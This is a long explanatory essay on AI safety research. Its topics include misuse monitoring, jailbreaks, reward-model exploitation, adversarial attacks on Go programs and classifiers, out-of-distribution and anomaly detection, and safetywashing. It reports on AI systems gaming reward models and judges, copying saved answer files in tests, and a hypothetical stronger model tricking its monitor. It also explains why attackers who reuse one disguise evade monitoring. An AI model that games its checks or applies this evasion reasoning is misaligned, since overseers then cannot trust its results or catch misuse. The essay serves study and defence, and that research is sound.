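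The plan works better against some dangers than others. Greenblatt notes that cybercriminals might need 100,000 queries to do $100 million of damage, which gives a company more time to notice them. But a company could hardly remove programming from its main model or check the identity of everyone who uses it to write code. The plan is also weaker if a weapon-maker needs only a few brilliant answers. If a user makes only ten dangerous queries, the chance of catching them falls from 99.4% to 40%.

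### When one evasion keeps working

The calculation assumes that each query gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the user. That would be roughly right if the monitors' mistakes were unrelated, but an attacker who finds a way to disguise queries from them will use it again.

Suppose that 5% of disguises alert the monitors every time and the other 95% never do. Any single query still has a 5% chance of exposing the user. But a user who sticks to one disguise is either caught on the first query or never caught, so the chance of catching them within 100 queries is still 5%. If the user instead asks ten questions under each of ten unrelated disguises, the monitors get ten independent chances to catch them.

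| Independent chances to catch the user | Probability of catching them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 5.0% |

Even a fairly small shared blind spot greatly reduces the share of attackers caught. If one attacker in five can always evade the monitors, and the monitors catch the others 6.25% of the time per query, the average detection rate is still 5% per query. But the company now catches only 80% of attackers over 100 queries, and further queries hardly raise that figure.

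Universal jailbreaks are disguises of this kind, at least against the main model. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), FAR.AI researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks that needed little skill and took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. Each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area. The quickest, a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, worked unchanged on every request.

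However, a jailbreak that fools a chatbot may not fool a varied set of monitors, especially if they check different parts of a conversation at random. Greenblatt puts most weight on banning users for failed attempts, which could stop them before they learn which disguises work. In a typical test, attackers see at once that an attempt has failed and can try again. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to find one serious flaw, which would be very hard to do from accounts that kept getting banned.

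Stronger classifiers therefore make monitoring more effective, because they force attackers to make more attempts. At Gray Swan's 2.9% success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, someone who needed 100 answers and a new jailbreak for each would make about 3,400 attempts, giving monitors far more chances to catch them. Someone with a universal jailbreak might need only 100 attempts. This is a good reason to concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, even if occasional harmful answers still get through.

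Attackers could also practise on other systems before approaching the real one. Greenblatt wants testers to be able to do the same, including on a mock-up of the safeguards built from open models. The company would pass only if experts in biology and AI who made about 50 varied dangerous queries were very likely to be caught. O'Gara pointed out at the time that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. The long trials of Anthropic's classifiers measured whether people could get answers, not whether the company would have caught them, so they do not fill this gap.

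### Models that anyone can download

None of these defences work for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The person running it can leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing, and there is no account to ban. Developers also cannot fix copies that people already have, so the jailbreak for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro will keep working on those copies indefinitely. Greenblatt says his plan does not help with open models.

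Closed models can have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes vulnerabilities in fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, despite the companies' restrictions on training data. But a company can tighten those restrictions or stop offering fine-tuning.

The value of jailbreak defences therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data. A month earlier, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) had put it at less than a year and shrinking. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open models is closing its gap with the United States. These comparisons are of general ability, so the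 gap in dangerous biological knowledge could be wider or narrower.

Suppose a closed model becomes good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an open model catches up six months later. Perfect jailbreak defences on the closed model would delay novices from getting this help by six months. The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", and governments could use it to improve vaccines, disease surveillance or checks on DNA orders. Six months is short for any of these, but much better than nothing.

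Jailbreak defences stay useful for longer if models keep getting more dangerous as they become more capable. Next year's closed models may be able to help with attacks that next year's open models cannot, and their safeguards would then restrict help that attackers could not get from open models. The defences would stop mattering only if open models caught up completely or became so capable that extra ability no longer helped an attacker. They could lose much of their value sooner if attackers found that an older open model was good enough.

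Developers of open models can check for this before release. In August 2025 OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the retrained model still performed worse than the company's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. That was a sensible basis for releasing gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about the stronger open models that other developers have released since.

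Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising for open models, because it does not rely on a safeguard that users can switch off. Bengio and colleagues report that this may work better against complicated tasks, such as developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But developers cannot be sure of finding every harmful document in such large collections, and a determined user could try to teach the model the missing material.

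## Does aligning AI depend on models that cannot be fooled?

Developers use AI models to train other AI models because people cannot read every answer a model gives during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers and learns to produce more of the kind the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training can steer the chatbot towards them even without an attacker.

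This is the main argument for a link between robustness research and misaligned AI.

### How picking the best answer can pick out mistakes

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-*n* selection, where a chatbot writes *n* answers to a question and the reward model picks one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. We can picture them as a good answer, a mediocre one, and a bad one that the reward model overrates because of its impressive style.

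| Answer | How often the chatbot writes it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but impressive | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks useful in a casual test. But the bad answer gets the highest score whenever it appears, and the chance that it appears at least once among *n* answers is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The averages for different values of *n* follow from that.

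| Answers to choose from | Bad answer wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it removes mediocre answers. Choosing from 100 answers gives a much worse result than taking the first one, even though it has the highest average score in the table.

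Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern when they optimised language models against reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between score and true quality grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. However, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the experiments measured "true quality" using another fixed reward model standing in for people, so the results may not carry over exactly to human judgements.

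Some errors in a reward model do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Errors are dangerous when they put a bad answer above the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that even a middling score for a bad answer can slow training, because the model being trained may settle on that answer for a while. A reward model therefore has to be right about the answers that training favours, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

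### FAR.AI's argument

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI argue that this problem applies to most plans for aligning AI. Such plans usually have a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. If the main system can exploit a helper's mistakes, it may end up misaligned even though the helper was well meant. Gleave and colleagues used their own judgement to rate five approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

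| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, strengthened by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
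| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two approaches carry the most risk because training directly rewards the main system for raising the helper's score. Imitation gives the system little incentive to fool anyone, but limits it to roughly human performance. An auditing tool is fairly safe if developers use it once, at the end. If they adjust the system after every failed check and test it again, they may gradually select one that passes without being any safer.

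Gleave and colleagues estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. They count the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still makes harmless mistakes.

They were most enthusiastic about "fault-tolerant" alignment, which would work even if the helpers had flaws. For example, developers could use several very different helpers and keep the main system from training against them. They could also return the main system to an earlier version each time they corrected the reward model, so that the system would not keep behaviour learned from the old flaw.

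### Go programs with a blind spot

The argument would be much weaker if systems stopped being exploitable once they became capable enough. Go is a good test because the best programs play far better than any human and have trained against an opponent from the start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

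The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which made KataGo more than strong enough to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

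The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

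- **More training on ring positions.** A retrained attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Another found a new trick that involved no ring, and won 91% against a version examining 512 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program beat nearly all the attackers that it had trained against. A new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
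- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a professional-level program on a vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual design. It also lost to ring attacks.

Human players easily learn to deal with every version of the ring, but the programs learned to resist only particular versions. This is strong evidence that skill alone does not remove blind spots. It is weaker evidence about how quickly training would exploit a reward model, because these attackers practised at length against opponents that never changed, while developers can correct a reward model during training.

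### A filter for injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to build a classifier that would almost never fail (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model added one sentence to a short excerpt from a story, and the classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. The researchers treated each missed fictional injury as a catastrophe, to practise for settings where a single failure would be catastrophic.

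The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then on three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, the language model GPT-3 reworded them, and contractors wrote more with a tool that highlighted important words and suggested replacements. Training on these attacks at least doubled the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not improve results on ordinary text, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

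A classifier that a contractor can fool in half an hour is far from reliable. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes finding a passage in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier assigned that passage a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

The team later said its first announcement had been too positive, and gave several reasons for the weak result. Its instructions had led contractors to write borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had been hurt the day before, so the classifier saw few blatant ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. Finally, it was too small to learn much from the attacks, and at an ordinary threshold it still let through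 more than 99% of the tool-assisted ones in a validation set.

The researchers concluded that robustness would be difficult to achieve, but not that it was impossible. They also criticised their own choice of task. A well-meaning model can overlook an injury because it misunderstands a sentence, but the catastrophes that worry them most, such as an AI hacking the data centre that runs it, take great skill, so a model with the right aims could avoid them by not attempting them. This is also a reason to doubt that fixing a classifier's perceptual mistakes helps much with alignment.

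### Do bigger models resist better?

FAR.AI has tested whether making models larger solves the problem. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* cites reward models as one reason for the research, describing a "student" model that learns to exploit its "teacher". The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), covered language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks had a clear right answer, such as whether an email was spam, and the attacker added a short string of text to the end of the input. Two tasks, which involved judging whether an answer was helpful or harmless, were similar to what a reward model does.

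Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack worked nearly every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds and resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the added text near the end of the message. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

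When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the early results, Gleave (2024) said that defenders still had to use orders of magnitude more computation than attackers.

That ratio is discouraging for a company facing outside attackers, but less so for one training its own chatbot, because that company controls how hard the chatbot is optimised against the reward model. Developers commonly penalise a chatbot for drifting far from its starting point, which limits how many of the reward model's mistakes the chatbot can find.

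### When training finds the flaws

An empty answer can fool at least some graders, much as a pattern can fool a camera. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that mark answers against a correct reference answer. Some accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", up to 80% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review, reports that a model in training learned to use such openings on its own and ended up writing little else.

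Other flaws in reward models and AI judges are less bizarre. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a change to an agent's instructions raised its pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by matching the judge's phrasing, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

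Agents can also cheat without fooling a model. Some agents in the same study opened saved result files and copied the expected answer, which even a perfect judge might have marked as correct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use software tools, and its exploits include leaked answers and altered constraints. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Preventing this kind of cheating depends more on better-designed tests and file permissions than on robust reward models.

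A flaw also does no damage unless the model's answers trigger it during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports on models trained with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer not set in a box, the usual format for a final answer in mathematics. One model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another, which the researchers had not prepared with examples of the trick, produced five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

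Adversarial training can make reward models harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), chatbots trained with a reward model hardened this way kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF, although their best performance was only slightly higher. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), chatbots trained with hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers. These gains are useful in ordinary training, but neither experiment tested whether the hardened reward models prevented a dangerous form of misalignment.

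### What if mistakes are cheap?

Ryan Greenblatt, whose plan for monitoring misuse appears in the previous section, disputes FAR.AI's argument. In ordinary RLHF, he says, a chatbot that exploits the reward model produces bad answers, and the reward model improves when people see some of those answers and rate them poorly. The reward model only has to judge the current chatbot's answers correctly, not every possible input. Poor robustness would therefore make training more expensive, because developers would need more human feedback, but it would not make it dangerous. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem, since it is hard to sell a chatbot that writes nonsense.

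Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who worked on the injury classifier, agrees that robustness matters little in such low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does much harm and developers can correct errors as they go.

Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF, but thought that the amount of feedback could become impractical. If people had to correct nearly every exploit separately, they might as well grade the chatbot themselves. The survey of reward hacking gives him some support, reporting that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows the problem but helps less each time. He also worried that an AI system once rewarded for bad behaviour might learn from correction to hide it better. Greenblatt saw little reason to expect that occasional errors would cause this.

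They disagree most about work that people cannot judge. Greenblatt's method needs somebody to recognise a bad answer, which is easy when the answer is a lone colon but hard when it is a long computer program with a subtle flaw. Scalable oversight is meant for work this hard to judge, where a person may have no correction to give. Greenblatt thinks the same reasoning about feedback applies to scalable oversight too. His view fits today's chatbots well so far, since RLHF works despite flawed reward models, but that is weak evidence about systems whose work nobody can check.

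Shlegeris thinks robustness matters much more where one mistake could be disastrous. If a weaker, trusted model reviews the actions of a stronger one that may be misaligned, the stronger model might trick it into approving something catastrophic. The stronger model might get few chances, because the company would hopefully notice failed attempts and respond.

Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, replied that he and a colleague had written years earlier that systems monitoring AI for destructive behaviour would need to withstand adversaries. Shlegeris thought the earlier passage made a different point, closer to FAR.AI's. Hendrycks also said he had come to see robustness as much more tractable for language models than for image classifiers, where progress had been extremely slow.

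### Which papers the argument brings in

The argument covers research on models that train or check other AI systems, including reward models, language-model judges, overseers and monitors. An estimator can usually tell from a paper's abstract whether it studies one of these. Redwood's injury classifier qualifies because it was a trial version of such a model. The Go experiments and the study of model size also qualify, because they test whether more capable systems remain exploitable.

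Few of these papers are about images. *CriticHack* (2026) is an exception that studies reward models that judge robots from visual input. Training against these models made the robots more successful at their tasks but also made one kind of failure more common. Most papers on CIFAR-10 study classifiers that aren't used to check another system. The Go and injury experiments give little reason to think resistance to tiny changes in a photograph would make a reward model harder to exploit.

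Gleave and colleagues did not extend their argument to the whole field. They called adversarial robustness a "relatively crowded area", advised people to be selective about projects, and recommended work on realistic attackers and on systems that resemble advanced AI. They also warned against treating "safety" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing.

Someone who accepts the low-stakes objection would count even fewer papers as AI safety work. They would still include research on monitors that must catch a single catastrophic action, but would class a method that stops a reward model from overrating apologies as product improvement.

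## Is detecting unfamiliar inputs safety research or ordinary reliability engineering?

Definitions of AI safety differ on whether to include defence against attackers, but they generally include out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most research on it has modest aims, such as stopping a classifier trained only on cats and dogs from labelling an aeroplane as either. That is ordinary reliability engineering, but it would bear on catastrophic risk if the same methods could detect when an AI system was pursuing the wrong goal or hiding what it was doing.

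### How a detector scores an input

A detector gives each input a score for how unusual it looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors rely on an existing classifier. For each category *c*, the classifier calculates a number *z*_c, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*_c = exp(*z*_c) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)].

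Three scores are common:

- The highest class probability is the largest *p*_c. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- The energy score is −log[exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]. A high value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Distance in feature space uses the features *h*, the numbers that the network calculates just before the logits. It is the smallest value, over all categories, of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c). Here *μ*_c is the average of the features for category *c* in the training data, and *S* describes how the features usually vary around those averages. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

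Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 5, 1 and 0 for one picture, and 1, −3 and −4 for another. The highest probability is 97.6% for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy is about −5.0 for the first picture and −1.0 for the second, so an energy detector would score the second as less familiar.

The distance formula accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, a feature 0.5 away from its average adds 0.25 to the distance when its standard deviation is 1, but 25 when its standard deviation is 0.1.

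### Near and far

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. They also set the threshold so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of one kind of input, familiar or unfamiliar, and report its error rate on the other kind.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares nearly 40 methods on standard image sets. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, the "near" sets contain other objects, such as bottles and apples, while the "far" sets contain images such as handwritten digits and textures. The table gives AUROC for five methods.

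| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Distance to category averages | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH, which simplifies the features before scoring | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

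No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. The gap between the near and far sets on ImageNet exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted those sets by how difficult they were for detectors.

Some newer detectors use models trained to relate pictures to text. With ImageNet as the familiar data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on a far set of textures and 84.2% on NINCO, one of the near sets. At the 95% setting, the error rates were 18.2% on the textures and 60.9% on NINCO. Telling handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs is now essentially solved, with an AUROC of 100%, but unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones still cause many errors.

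A useful detector also has to let some unusual pictures through without flagging them. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the classifier should label it as one. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures to the familiar set, all the current approaches had serious difficulty.

### Ten unfamiliar inputs in a million

Even a detector that does well on these tests can be hard to use if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which ten are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. It will catch nine or ten of the unfamiliar inputs but also raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 5,300 will be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one familiar input in 105,000.

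The standard tests hide this problem because so many of their pictures are unfamiliar. OpenOOD's ImageNet test has 45,000 familiar pictures, and just one of its sets of similar but unfamiliar pictures has 49,000.

False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little effort. A company might be willing to run a slower check on 5% of its inputs. If that check had the same error rates as the detector but made unrelated mistakes, about 2,500 false alarms and nine real ones would remain. As with layers of jailbreak defences, the extra check would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the detector.

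### Doubt about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better scoring formula won't fix detectors of this kind. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own categories apart. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the distance method achieved an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

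Class probabilities have a different weakness, since they measure doubt about which label is right, not whether the input is familiar. A model may rightly be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows two of the categories at once, and it may be confident about an unfamiliar one that closely resembles a single category. Across 14 image models, detectors based on logits missed more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, these detectors missed more than 92% of inputs from a different task.

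Adding an "anything else" category helps only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier later receives. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures outside its categories improved detection on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. A car maker might therefore have to choose between a camera that is better at recognising pedestrians in fog and one that is better at detecting that the conditions are unfamiliar.

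Detection improves only slowly with larger models and more training data. Even the largest model that Li and colleagues tested had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of near inputs, and no detector using that model's features could remove this error. Li and colleagues make a strong case that these detectors will never be fully reliable, though one with an AUROC of 96% on far inputs could still be useful to a factory.

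### The right skills and the wrong goal

The most direct link between unfamiliar conditions and misaligned AI is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting coins in a game where the coin is always at the end of the level might learn to run to the end instead. Both goals would produce the same behaviour until the coin was placed somewhere else, when the agent would still jump the obstacles skilfully but run past the coin.

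*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classes goal misgeneralization as an out-of-distribution failure and demonstrates it with agents trained on Procgen, a set of games whose randomly generated levels encourage general skills. The agents still failed after slight changes to the games. More varied training reduced the problem.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which a system simply becomes incompetent in new conditions. A remedy for one can make the other worse. An agent that predicted the effects of its actions better would be more competent in unfamiliar conditions, but if it had the wrong goal, it would also pursue that goal more effectively. Research on keeping classifiers accurate in fog or in a new hospital is about competence, so it does not automatically help with goals.

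*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) directly addresses the goals an agent learns. Suppose each coin is worth one point and one training level in 1,000 has its coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.001 points per level on average, so training for the highest average reward does little to correct it. But its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is one point on the unusual level. Training that minimises the largest expected regret therefore concentrates on that level.

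The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that nearly maximises average reward, but not training that nearly minimises the largest expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted the problem better than a standard method, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. The approach still needs some training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions, and these are easy to create in a game with coins but much harder to create for a general-purpose AI system.

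### An unusual picture or an unusual motive

An OOD detector could easily miss the misplaced coin, because the coin, the obstacles and the background are all familiar and the agent runs to the end as confidently as ever. A new background colour might trigger the detector even though it had no effect on the agent's goal. The detector measures how unusual an input looks, whereas somebody overseeing a possibly misaligned system wants to know whether the system is acting for an unusual reason. Such a system might do harm in response to an ordinary request, for example when asked to update some software at a time when nobody is checking.

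*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection as flagging actions that a model takes for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. This approach examines the model's internal calculations and requires a reliable way to divide the network into separate mechanisms. A leading current method can show which internal features are active, but not which mechanisms are.

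In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on language models with built-in quirks. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

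Anthropic's weapons filter of 2026 also reads a model's internal calculations, but it was trained on examples of the harm it is meant to detect. An anomaly detector is trained only on examples of normal behaviour. Its main attraction is that it might therefore catch a plan nobody had imagined, but the lack of harmful examples also makes the task much harder. If a model already had a hidden aim when its developers recorded its normal behaviour, the reasoning behind that aim would count as normal. And if only ten actions in a million were sabotage, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50,000 harmless actions for investigators to check.

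Research on anomalies inside language models is clearly relevant to loss of control, and it uses a few general methods from OOD detection. For example, researchers can apply the same distance formula to a language model's features as to an image classifier's. But sharing a few methods is a poor reason to count all of the hundreds of papers on unfamiliar images as safety research.

### Does safety improve with capability anyway?

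One way to separate safety research from ordinary engineering is to ask whether a property improves anyway as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of models. Their title is a name for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. For language models, they used this procedure:

1. Collect the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale.
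2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, and use it to give each model a single capability score. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite ones give −100%, and unrelated ones give about zero.

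The capability score for image models was their accuracy on ImageNet. Correlations below 40% counted as low. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to be safer.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on natural photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Accuracy on language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
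| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Resistance to changes of up to 8/255 per colour value | −41.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts collected from users | −31.4% |
| GCG | Resistance to text found by an automated attack | −28.4% |
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration together | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |

The two calibration figures are for language models and give each measure's correlation with accuracy on the same questions. They differ so much because RMS calibration error measures the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, while the Brier score averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, so a model also gets a better Brier score for being right.

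Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always states 99% and is right 90% of the time. If we compare the stated confidence only with whether each answer is right, their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.098, where lower is better. The second model scores better even though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on honesty about uncertainty when its model had only become more accurate.

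Ren and colleagues did not test OOD detection because they excluded anomaly detection, which lacked well-established benchmarks. The closest benchmark in their study is ImageNet-A, which measures whether a classifier labels difficult pictures correctly, not whether it detects that they are unusual.

The negative correlation for gradient attacks may reflect which models were tested. Most were versions of four network designs, adversarially trained at different strengths. Stronger adversarial training raises resistance and lowers ordinary accuracy, which would produce a negative correlation even if capability in a wider sense had no effect on resistance.

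Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Their rule would exclude ImageNet-A but include tests of robustness to tiny changes in photographs, which have little to do with catastrophe. They accept that a low correlation with general capability does not show that a test is good.

### Can a property matter if it improves anyway?

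An AI system that runs a power station needs to recognise unfamiliar conditions, even if larger models are better at doing so. A high correlation therefore cannot show that a property is irrelevant to safety. The correlation is better evidence about which problems to prioritise, because safety researchers may achieve more on those that ordinary progress will not solve. Whether an estimator should count work that would happen anyway is a separate question.

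Even as a guide to priorities, a correlation between rankings doesn't show how large the improvement is. If five models of increasing capability scored 50.1%, 50.2%, 50.3%, 50.4% and 50.5% on a safety test, the correlation would be 100%, but capability would be nowhere near solving the problem. A reader raised a similar point in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online summary of the study. Another suggested that newer models might be safer because their developers had done more safety work, not because the models were more capable. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and might not last, but defended them as a practical starting point.

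Researchers on OOD detection can partly answer the charge of safetywashing, because they often compare detectors on the same classifier, so that a better score cannot come from a better classifier. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers keep to such conventions once a test becomes popular. The results above show how easily they could drop this one, since the 84.2% on NINCO in 2026 came from a detector built on a different kind of model from the one behind the 2023 figures.

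Later studies have tested parts of the pattern on newer models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used two knowledge tests to score the capability of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the group to about 40 models, the correlations changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, though chance could explain both changes. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

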